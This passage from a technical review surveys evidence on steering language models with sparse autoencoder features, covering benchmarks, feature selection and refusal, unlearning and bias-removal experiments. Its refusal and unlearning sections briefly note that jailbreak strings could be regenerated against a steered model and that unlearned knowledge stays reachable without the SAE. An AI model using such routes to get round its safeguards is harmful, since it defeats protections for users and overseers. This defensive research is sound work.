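The strictest penalty gave slightly better results than no penalty, but the two weaker penalties gave worse ones, which is hard to explain if less overlap always means less interference. For animal swaps, the strictest penalty kept more of the wording (0.819 compared with 0.761). For location swaps, it barely affected the wording but reduced the change in active features from 0.236 to 0.182. In Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties again made the new name appear more often and the old one less often. With the strictest penalty, the SAE on Gemma also used only about two thirds as many features as it did without a penalty.

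Steering a feature can affect other concepts even when the SAE's directions are perpendicular, because later layers may measure concepts along different directions from those the SAE uses to write them. In the earlier example with two directions, a later layer measured the second concept along (0.6, 0.8). An edit along (1, 0) would change that measurement by the same amount even if the SAE's own second direction were (0, 1). Fine-tuning the model around the SAE may reduce such mismatches, but the penalty doesn't require this. Mueller and colleagues raise the same concern, suggesting that methods that favour orthogonal features may not find independent mechanisms.

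Names are also an easy case, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, because the answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't depend on the name of the person in it. The side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet were between related concepts, such as views on abortion and immigration. Nobody has yet shown that a more orthogonal SAE would separate such concepts.

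## Why a feature that detects a concept may not control it

A label based on the text that activates a feature describes what the encoder detects, but the effect of steering depends on what the later layers do with the decoder direction. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) give an example from Gemma-2-2B in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. One feature is active on the names of months, so "months" is a reasonable label for it, but steering with it makes the model write the digits of years. The feature is active only on a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next.

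### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure detection and control separately. Both scores start from the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix directly to a feature, skipping the layers in between, to get a logit weight for each token. They keep the 20 tokens with the highest weights. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list.

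For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where r is the token's rank among the model's predictions, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 1,000 lowers P by less than half a percent. In practice, the score is close to the probability of the likeliest listed token after steering.

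Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Both scores were low in the layers between. Very few features scored high on both.

A layer-8 feature for the word "primary", for example, has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with it makes the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it produces a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Some of the few features with high scores on both behave more like the first example, such as one for "contact" that fills the text with "lenses".

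A plausible explanation is that an edit in an early layer resembles a change to the word the model has just read, so the later layers predict what usually follows the new word. An edit near the end passes through few layers and acts more directly on the prediction of the next word.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, find a similar division in Llama-3.1-8B from the weights alone. They compare each feature's encoder weights with the model's input embeddings, and its decoder direction with the output matrix. Encoder weights that match a coherent group of input tokens are common in early layers and almost absent after the first third of the layers. Almost no features in the earliest layers have a decoder direction that promotes a coherent group of output tokens, but more than half of those in the final layer do.

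In Gemma, the early layers also contain many decoder directions that appear to promote coherent sets of tokens. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens, so a direction that resembles the input embedding of "primary" will also appear to promote "primary" under the logit lens. This probably helps explain how an early feature can have a coherent list of promoted tokens without making the model produce them. Liu and Deng also point out that a feature may affect which positions later layers attend to without matching any token, an effect the logit lens can't show.

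Choosing features by output score improved steering in Arad and colleagues' tests. They counted how often the listed tokens appeared in generated passages of up to 20 tokens. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 per passage without a filter to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. However, the output score and this measure of success use the same list of tokens, so they are partly bound to agree.

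The AxBench results are more independent, because a language model judges whether the text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. After Arad and colleagues removed features with output scores below 0.1, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B scored 0.546 out of 2 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. In their own rerun without the filter, it scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering raised the scores by 86% and 21%. They report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare the filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had published.

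The filter also removes the rejected features' concepts, so the higher average covers fewer concepts. The filter helps someone decide which features to trust, but it doesn't help with a concept whose only feature was rejected. A later rebuttal of AxBench found that the output score added little.

### Effects that change with the context

The logit lens gives each feature one list of promoted tokens, but the feature may promote different tokens in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much these effects vary. They used three SAEs of about 65,000 features each, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they collected up to 64 contexts in which it was active. In each context they ran the later layers twice, once on the SAE's reconstruction and once on the same reconstruction with the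 feature ablated, and recorded the change in the logits, Δ. To see whether the changes agree, they computed the average cosine similarity between contexts:

C = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ)

The sum covers all ordered pairs of different contexts, and n is the number of contexts. If C is close to 1, ablating the feature always pushes the logits in nearly the same direction. In the one-layer model of *Towards Monosemanticity*, C would be close to 1 for every feature, because each has a nearly fixed list of logit weights.

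The first group of features came from RAVEL's test of changing a city's country, and 10,632 of them had enough usable contexts. Only 25 of these (about 0.2%) had one consistent direction. Another 2,032 (19%) had some simpler structure, usually because the changes stayed within a few dimensions. The rest were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns Hoang and colleagues looked for.

The second group came from tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt. The model had to copy the word that followed an earlier sequence, look up a label, apply a rule about invented words, or translate a word after seeing examples. Hoang and colleagues selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples in a task. This gave 239 features across the four tasks and three SAEs, with some counted for more than one task. Only three had a consistent direction. Yet ablating nine of the selected features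 in the TopK SAE reduced accuracy on the label task from 100% to 18%, while ablating comparable random sets left it at 94% on average.

A feature that helps the model copy words can't have a fixed output direction, because the word to copy changes. Removing the feature should mainly lower the logit for "apple" when the word to copy is "apple", and the logit for "car" when it is "car". These two changes are perpendicular (their cosine similarity is zero). With 100 equally common words, the average of the 100 directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each of them. Adding that average to the logits would make all 100 words slightly more likely without favouring the right one.

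Hoang and colleagues conclude that fixed steering vectors may not be enough to control operations like copying. But a fixed edit at layer 12 can affect the logits differently in different contexts, because later layers can combine it with the context. The same vector might therefore strengthen copying whatever word is being copied. Similarly, a feature for French would have to promote different words in different sentences, and it could still be an excellent control for language. The low counts are strong evidence against describing a feature by one list of promoted tokens, but weaker evidence against steering with that feature.

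The figure of 25 in 10,632 may also understate how consistent the important factual features are. The researchers counted any effect larger than numerical zero and compared only directions, so features with tiny, erratic effects count as much as influential ones. The study covers one layer of one model, and the results could differ in later layers, where less computation remains to change the effect.

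### Why correlations don't determine effects

People often look for a feature by checking which activations go up and down with a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such observations generally can't determine what an edit will do. Let F(x) be the model's output for an activation x, such as the log-probability of the right answer. Suppose that the observed activations differ from one another only within some subspace, and let ζ be a vector perpendicular to it. Now define a second function,

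F′(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

where x₁ is one of the observed activations. F and F′ agree on every observed activation, so every correlation, probe and difference in means is the same for both. But an edit δ changes F′ by δ · ζ more than it changes F. If δ points even partly outside the subspace, one can choose ζ to make this difference any positive or negative number. The observations therefore don't even fix the sign of the effect.

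Suppose that two coordinates of an activation are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe that regresses the output on the first coordinate has a slope of 1, which suggests that raising that coordinate by 1 would raise the output by 1. But raising it alone does not change the output. Similarly, a feature can correlate perfectly with a behaviour without causing it, because it always occurs with the feature that the later layers use.

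A researcher who has the model's weights can do better than observe. The gradient of F gives the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves in each direction, and one backward pass through the model computes it. Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of an edit as the average of δ · ∇F over prompts. Their main theorem splits the difference between a linear probe's prediction and this estimate exactly into three terms:

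- The first arises when the slope across prompts differs from the model's local sensitivity, because the output responds in a curved way.
- The second arises when the probe's score rises and falls together with parts of the activation that the edit leaves alone, or when the edit changes parts that the probe doesn't read. This term accounts for the whole error in the two-coordinate example.
- The third arises when the edit tends to be larger on prompts where the model is more, or less, sensitive to it. This can happen with ablation, but not with adding a fixed vector.

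Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Ablating the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though the first edit was four times as large. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

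Wider tests covered GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B. For ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the effect's sign 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. It read only the last token, and many features were active only on earlier ones. Probes that read every position avoided most of this problem but still overestimated the effects.

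The gradient was also better at choosing features. It ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 comparisons, while the original discovery method did so in 3 and the probe in 1. But a feature with a large effect on the right answer may also have side effects, as Mueller and colleagues found when they chose features by estimated effect.

The gradient approximates the effect of small edits. Its predictions still had the right sign for nearly all features when the edit was as large as the feature's maximum activation. But at five times the maximum, a common strength in steering demonstrations, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

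Two other results count against choosing features by detection alone. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that features chosen because they classified a concept more accurately were slightly worse at steering, with an average score of 0.157 instead of 0.165. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. Features whose directions were similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so the paper proposes including features that have split from the same concept.

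### One feature at different strengths

A label can also pass a steering test at one strength and fail at another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* examines a feature of Qwen3-1.7B that is active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Its natural label is AI self-disclaimer. One would expect adding the feature to preserve or increase such disclaimers, but when the researchers asked the model questions about itself, they became rarer in both directions:

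| Multiple of the feature's direction added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

At strength 500, the model often adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher. The researchers interpret the disclaimer and the philosophical voice as expressions of one direction at different strengths. But only 12 of the 96 answers at strength 500 were free of heavy repetition, so damage to the model could explain part of the change. Standard checks had flagged none of the answers as degenerate.

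A feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Subtracting 200 times its direction reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share of answers written mainly as "we" from 6% to 100%. Nearly 90% of these answers were free of heavy repetition. The fall in disclaimers was expected from the feature's label, but the switch to "we" was not. The researchers also screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch. For most of those features, the text was already degenerate at the strengths where its style changed, so the screen is weak evidence about how common such switches are.

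Steering with one feature also may not reveal the effects it has in combination with others. In Qwen, the researchers subtracted the disclaimer feature and two others, for philosophy of mind and for wonder, from activations on unrelated tasks. Subtracting any one of them at a moderate strength left a tomato soup recipe intact. Subtracting all three at the same strength sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of ingredients. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations about equally. Five other sets of three features never produced it. None of the three features' labels indicates a role in writing recipes.

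### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with an automated score like those described earlier, and measured steering with AxBench's method on 100 concepts per SAE.

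Kendall's τ measures how well the two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of SAEs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here τ was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, where τ was 0.54, and disappeared among those with several hundred features active per token.

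This comparison is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable features within an SAE steer better than the others. That question matters more to someone choosing a feature.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much steering changes the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens. They define

C = −(1/k) Σ log p

where the sum covers the k likeliest tokens, and rank features by the size of the change in C. This requires no label, because it ignores which tokens become likelier. The average steering scores were:

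| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an average improvement of 53% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. They tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which may have made their method look better than it would on new concepts.

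The correlation with interpretability reportedly vanishes after selection. The new τ is −0.07, but it relates interpretability to the percentage improvement from selection, not to the steering score afterwards. An SAE that steers badly at first has more room for a large percentage improvement. The result therefore shows only that interpretability doesn't predict how much selection will help, and interpretability may still matter among the best steering features.

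### Building the direction from its effects

If detecting a concept is a poor guide to controlling it, one remedy is to use a different vector for each. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared several ways to build a direction for a concept chosen in advance. They start from contexts that allow two continuations, such as "he" and "she". The difference-in-means method compares the activations after each word has been filled in. Their alternative compares the gradients for the two words before either appears, and averages the differences over many contexts. The resulting vector points towards the change in activation that would make one word more likely and the other less likely.

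Across 15 tasks and ten language models, vectors from activations were best at detecting concepts, while vectors from gradients were best at changing behaviour. Gradients with respect to the model's weights had the strongest effects, but gradients with respect to activations gave most of the same benefit without requiring edits to the weights. SAE features were far less effective than either gradient method at changing behaviour.

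Some of this advantage is expected, since a gradient is calculated from the words the edit is meant to promote. Calculating it also requires labelled examples of the concept, and the comparison doesn't establish that gradient vectors have fewer side effects.

Chalnev and colleagues use the SAE to measure the effects of steering. Their method, SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS), first steers the model with a vector and lets it generate text. It then runs that text through the unsteered model and records how much the average activation of each SAE feature has changed. Steering with the month feature increases the activation of features for the digits of years.

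Chalnev and colleagues repeated the measurement for 50,000 vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE, and fitted a linear function that predicts the effects y of any vector x:

y ≈ xM + b

Each column of M belongs to one feature, and column Mⱼ points in the direction predicted to increase feature j the most. The steering vector for that feature is

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

rescaled to length 1. The second term counteracts changes that tend to appear whichever vector one adds. To steer towards months, one would therefore look for whatever direction makes text about months appear, even if it differs from the month feature's decoder direction.

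They tested the method on nine topics, including weddings, anger and London. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each text fitted the topic and how coherent it was, and the final score is the product of the two ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages at the best strength for each method were:

| Steering vector | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's own decoder direction | 0.129 | 0.218 |
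| Difference in means | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.338 |

SAE-TS shows a large improvement over the decoder direction. For London in the smaller model, for example, the score rose from 0.006 to 0.538. Its advantage over difference-in-means vectors is less consistent. It scored higher on seven of nine topics in the smaller model, but in the larger one it scored lower on four and tied on one.

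Chalnev and colleagues describe SAE-TS as minimising side effects, but its formula has no term that keeps the other features unchanged. They also tried solving for a vector that would change only the target feature, and it scored only 0.120 on average in the smaller model. They suggest that SAE-TS accounts for side effects indirectly. Before measuring each vector's effects, they scaled it to raise the model's prediction loss by the same amount, so a vector that disturbed many other features had to be shorter and had less effect on the target.

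Their evaluation rewards text that is coherent and on topic, so steering can score well even if it changes other concepts. With very strong steering towards London, the model wrote almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions there. The method also requires the SAE used for measurement to have a feature for the target concept. The SAE for the larger model had no feature specific to London, so the researchers combined three related ones.

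*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) reuses the functions that Chalnev and colleagues fitted for both Gemma models. It replaces the single target feature with a set of features chosen by comparing desired and undesired examples, which helps when no single feature represents the concept. Its tests were limited to layer 12, the only layer with published functions for these models.

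*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) designs a steering vector without generating text. The method records how often each feature is active on examples of the desired output, then searches for a small combination of features that would bring the model's activations closer to that pattern. On Llama-3.1-8B, it steered the model towards six of seven types of question better than an existing SAE method did, although strong steering made the questions less fluent. The method predicts a vector's effect by passing the vector through the encoder of the same SAE. This takes much less compute than SAE-TS, but the prediction leaves out the response of later layers, which SAE-TS was designed to measure.

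## How SAE steering compares with other ways of changing behaviour

Steering with an SAE feature often has side effects, but so do prompts, fine-tuning and steering vectors made from labelled examples. Anyone choosing between these methods therefore needs to know how well each one works and what it damages.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues compared twelve methods on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, steering at two layers of each. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the labels that language models had written for the features of a Gemma Scope SAE. Every concept therefore came with a feature that was supposed to match it, whereas a user who starts with their own concept may not find one.

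The steered model answered ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for that concept and the other five to score it. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

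3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same scoring, publish some rated answers. While steering with a feature for alcohol, they asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The answer's ratings were 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score, the harmonic mean, was 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. While steering with a feature for China, they asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and the model recommended sights in Beijing. That answer's ratings were 2, 0 and 1, in the same order. Their ordinary average is 1, but their harmonic mean is 0, because the reciprocal of a rating grows without limit as the rating approaches zero.

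These are some of the average scores in AxBench:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
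| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

An answer scores 0 if any of its three ratings is 0, and between 1 and 2 otherwise. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most 16.5% of the answers steered with SAE features had no zero rating. For prompting, the share was at least 45%. AxBench thus mostly measures how often a method's answers get a zero on at least one scale.

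Difference-in-means vectors have less of an advantage over SAE features than one would expect from the averages. They did better on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, and on only 52% at the last layer tested. SAE features steered better than linear probes, although the probes were trained on labelled examples and were far better at detecting the concepts. Training a direction on labelled examples therefore doesn't always make it better for steering than an SAE feature. The best vector in the study averaged 0.543 and came from ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed to train one vector for both detection and steering.

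Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' low score. But when they used labelled examples to choose the features, steering became slightly worse, even though detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Labels that describe more accurately when a feature is active would therefore not be enough to improve steering.

The main steering method was to add the feature's decoder direction. Clamping the feature, as Anthropic does, scored only 0.088 on average. For every kind of vector tested, stronger steering made the model worse at following the instruction.

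### The rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen's partial rebuttal, published in May 2026, reports much better steering with SAE features in Gemma-2-9B. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, about subjects from cooking to physics. To match features to tags, they calculated the share of each post's tokens on which a feature was active, and predicted the tag whenever this share exceeded a threshold. With TP correct predictions, FP false alarms and FN misses, the match score is

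2TP / (2TP + w · FP + FN), where w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

Here π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a fixed reference rate that makes scores for rare and common tags comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, this makes w about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag. One feature flags 60 of them and 5 untagged posts, while another flags 90 of them and 40 untagged posts. The second feature has a slightly higher ordinary F1 score (0.78 to 0.73), but the first scores much higher on this one (0.57 to 0.30). The researchers chose this setting by trial and error to get higher ratings for including the concept. They suggest that it works well because people often leave out tags for topics they mention only briefly. It also favours features that rarely respond to anything other than the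 concept.

They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature–tag matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored about the same as LoRA's AxBench average for this model, which was about 0.6. Prompting still did better.

Wu and colleagues state that in AxBench they chose the steering strength "independently for every concept", although Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used one strength for all features and present their own tuning of each feature as a difference. Jørgensen and Hansen do tune more carefully, using 20 instructions per feature instead of ten and averaging over repeated splits. This probably explains little of the gain, because their scores for 100 random features with the original labels were close to those in AxBench. The switch from adding to clamping can't easily explain the gain either, since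 clamping did worse in AxBench.

The rebuttal's decision to keep only the best 50 matches is more important. AxBench sampled from the whole list of labelled features, while the rebuttal averages only over features chosen for being easy to match. The same SAE could produce both results. For example, if 50 of 500 features averaged 0.6 and the other 450 averaged 0.12, the overall average would be about 0.17.

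In a further test that supports this explanation, Jørgensen and Hansen compared random features with the ones their method had chosen, using the original labels for both. The chosen features steered better, even without the filter on output scores, so part of the gain comes from which features they kept. They used steering ratings to guide the method's settings, but chose each feature only by how well it detects a tag and by a quick test of its output, so someone could use the method in practice. However, it doesn't help with a concept that has no feature among the 50.

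The rest of the gain comes from the new labels. They may describe the features more accurately, but they are also easier concepts. A tag such as "baseball" is simpler to work into an answer than a typical automatic label, and prompting scored higher with the tags too. LoRA might also have improved, but its scores in the comparison come from AxBench's original concepts, so the result doesn't show that features match LoRA on the same task. The paper also has no difference-in-means scores for the new labels, so it doesn't overturn AxBench's ranking of difference-in-means vectors above SAE features.

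Better labels seem to account for a real part of the improvement. The rating for including the concept depends on the label, and on this rating alone, feature steering came close to prompting with the better labels but not with the original ones. Most of the remaining gap must therefore be in fluency and in following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage", which makes it less useful in a product than in research. They also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well, so the improvement may not extend far beyond Gemma.

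Some of the ratings are questionable. The researchers asked a model steered with a feature for training to draw a house in text characters. It built the house from the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, yet the judge gave the concept a 0. Other ratings seem generous. Asked to name a video channel about applying to graduate school, a model steered with a dinosaur feature suggested names for a dinosaur channel. It got full marks for following the instruction and 1.5 overall, although the steering had replaced the subject of the request. A high AxBench score is therefore weak evidence of selectivity, whichever method is used.

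### Making a model refuse

Refusal is a practical test of steering because users can't be relied on to prompt for it. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an attempt to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more dangerous requests. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer. They asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each feature to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the one that caused the most refusals of unsafe requests.

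The results for this feature, and for a system prompt telling the model to be responsible, were:

| | No steering | System prompt | Clamp to 10 | Clamp to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
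| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping the feature to 12 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 38 percentage points and refusals of safe ones by 62. It made the model refuse more often in general, without making it better at recognising unsafe prompts. The system prompt had much less effect on single requests but worked slightly better against attacks spread over several turns, and it left the model's abilities almost unchanged.

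The loss of ability is harder to explain than the extra refusals. The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was answering the questions but getting them wrong. On MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%, it chose option C disproportionately often. Reconstruction error was not the cause. According to the paper's main description of the method, the error was added back, and the model scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K when run on the SAE's reconstruction without steering.

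Steering with a feature for Western philosophy did comparable or greater damage, and at one point the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore looks more like the general effect of strong steering that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet than the result of a conflict between safety and ability.

The choice of feature made a large difference. Clamping the second-ranked feature to 12 raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 79.1% and of safe ones to 19.5%, while GSM8K accuracy fell only to 76.9%. The researchers ranked features by their effect on unsafe prompts alone, which favours features that make the model refuse everything. Ranking them by the difference between their effects on unsafe and safe prompts might have identified a better feature for steering.

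The most favourable result came from clamping both features to 4, a low strength, against GCG, an attack that adds a computer-generated string to a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 53.8% to 13.0%, with an MMLU score of 65.8% and a GSM8K score slightly above its normal level. The attack pushes the model away from refusing, so holding the refusal features on may directly oppose it. But the researchers generated the strings against the unsteered model, and an attacker who knew about the steering could generate new ones against the steered model.

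In Llama 3.1 8B, performance deteriorated even more suddenly. Clamping one feature at 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.9% to 60.7%. At 3.0, accuracy fell to 7.1%. Steering only when a separate classifier flags the prompt could avoid most of the harm to ordinary use, and the paper includes an early trial of this idea. However, the classifier, rather than the feature, would then be making the intervention selective.

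The paper doesn't compare the features with a difference-in-means vector for refusal. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later study of vectors made from labelled examples, included refusal among its six concepts. In Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary difference-in-means vector changed the behaviour in the intended direction on an extra 34% of 50 prompts. Cleaning up the vector with an SAE lowered the figure to between 26% and 32%, depending on the settings. The study didn't measure general ability, so it can't show which approach damages it less.

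### Unlearning

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a model while preserving the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to remove dangerous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. Changing a single biology feature could make a model fail some of the test questions, with few side effects outside biology. Changing several at once covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method.

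They also found that ablation was ineffective and that they had to clamp the features to negative values. Ablation fails if other features carry the same knowledge. Clamping a feature to a large negative value instead pushes the activation outside its normal range whenever biology comes up, which may disrupt the model's answer even if the knowledge is still there.

Unlike steering by addition, this use depends on when the feature is active. Intervening on a feature that also responded to cooking would damage answers about cooking, so the feature needs to be close to monosemantic in what activates it. The decoder direction matters less, because the aim is to disrupt the answer rather than to express another concept.

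Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiment into a standard test in SAEBench. They look for features that are often active on texts about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia, and clamp the top 10 or 20 to values from −25 to −200 wherever they are active. They try 16 combinations of settings and discard any that lower accuracy on unrelated questions below 99%. The SAE's score depends on the lowest accuracy on the biology questions among the settings that remain.

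The unrelated questions cover American history, geography, computer science and human aging. They would detect general damage but could easily miss damage to harmless biology, where side effects seem most likely. In tests of Gemma Scope, unlearning worked best in earlier layers, and SAEs at the last layers tested scored close to zero. Gemma-2-2B also performed well enough on only one of the available test sets for it to be usable, which limits what the benchmark can show.

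*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, a 2025 study, tests a method that intervenes only on inputs that a classifier based on SAE features identifies as relevant. It reports that this balanced forgetting and general ability better than leading methods based on fine-tuning, which reverses the earlier ranking. But much of the improvement comes from choosing when to intervene, so the features serve mainly as detectors, as they did for the trigger in the original experiment. Because the weights are unchanged, anyone who can run the model without the SAE can still access the knowledge.

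### Removing a spurious cue

SAEs have a more natural advantage when someone wants a classifier to ignore part of what it has learned. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called SHIFT. It was tested on a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier partly learned to recognise gender. A person looked through the features that influenced the classifier, decided which concerned gender, and ablated them. After retraining on the edited activations, the classifier was about as accurate at recognising professions as one trained on balanced data.

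SHIFT doesn't need biographies of female professors or male nurses. In the biased data, every professor is male and every nurse is female, so a difference-in-means vector for gender would be identical to one for profession. Gender and profession vary separately in general text, so an SAE trained on it can have different features for them.

Ablation is also more predictable here than in ordinary steering. If a linear classifier reads the activation along a vector v, ablating feature i changes its score by exactly

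−fᵢ(x) (v · dᵢ)

No later layers can change the effect. SHIFT therefore avoids one of the main reasons why features fail as controls of a language model.

Karvonen and colleagues automated SHIFT by replacing the person with a probe for the unwanted cue, and ablating the features that contribute most to the probe. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

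The three terms are the biased classifier's accuracy after ablation, its accuracy before ablation, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label alone, all measured on balanced test data. If these are 80%, 65% and 95%, then S = (80 − 65) / (95 − 65) = 0.5. The tests use four pairs of professions, with gender as the cue, and four pairs of product categories, with review sentiment as the cue.

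Matryoshka SAEs did best on this test. Among Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million features, wider ones generally did worse, possibly because they split gender across more features than the test ablates.

SHIFT's main practical benefit would be in situations where a person can recognise a bad feature but has no labelled examples of it. The automated version can't show this benefit, because its probe requires labels for the unwanted cue that vary independently of the profession. Anyone with such labels could use them to balance the training data or remove the cue with a supervised method. Karvonen and colleagues say that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of SAEBench's tasks, and that they kept these tasks to compare SAEs with each other.

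### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released Gemma Scope the year before, announced that it was giving less priority to basic research on SAEs. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* describes the team's attempt to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The team hoped that probes built from a few SAE features would be less likely than ordinary probes to learn accidental patterns in the training data, and so would work better on unfamiliar kinds of request.

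Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. Probes using around 20 features fit it well but were clearly worse on unfamiliar requests. This result agrees with the sparse probing studies described earlier and counts against premise 3, since features that matched the model's own variables should have generalised well.

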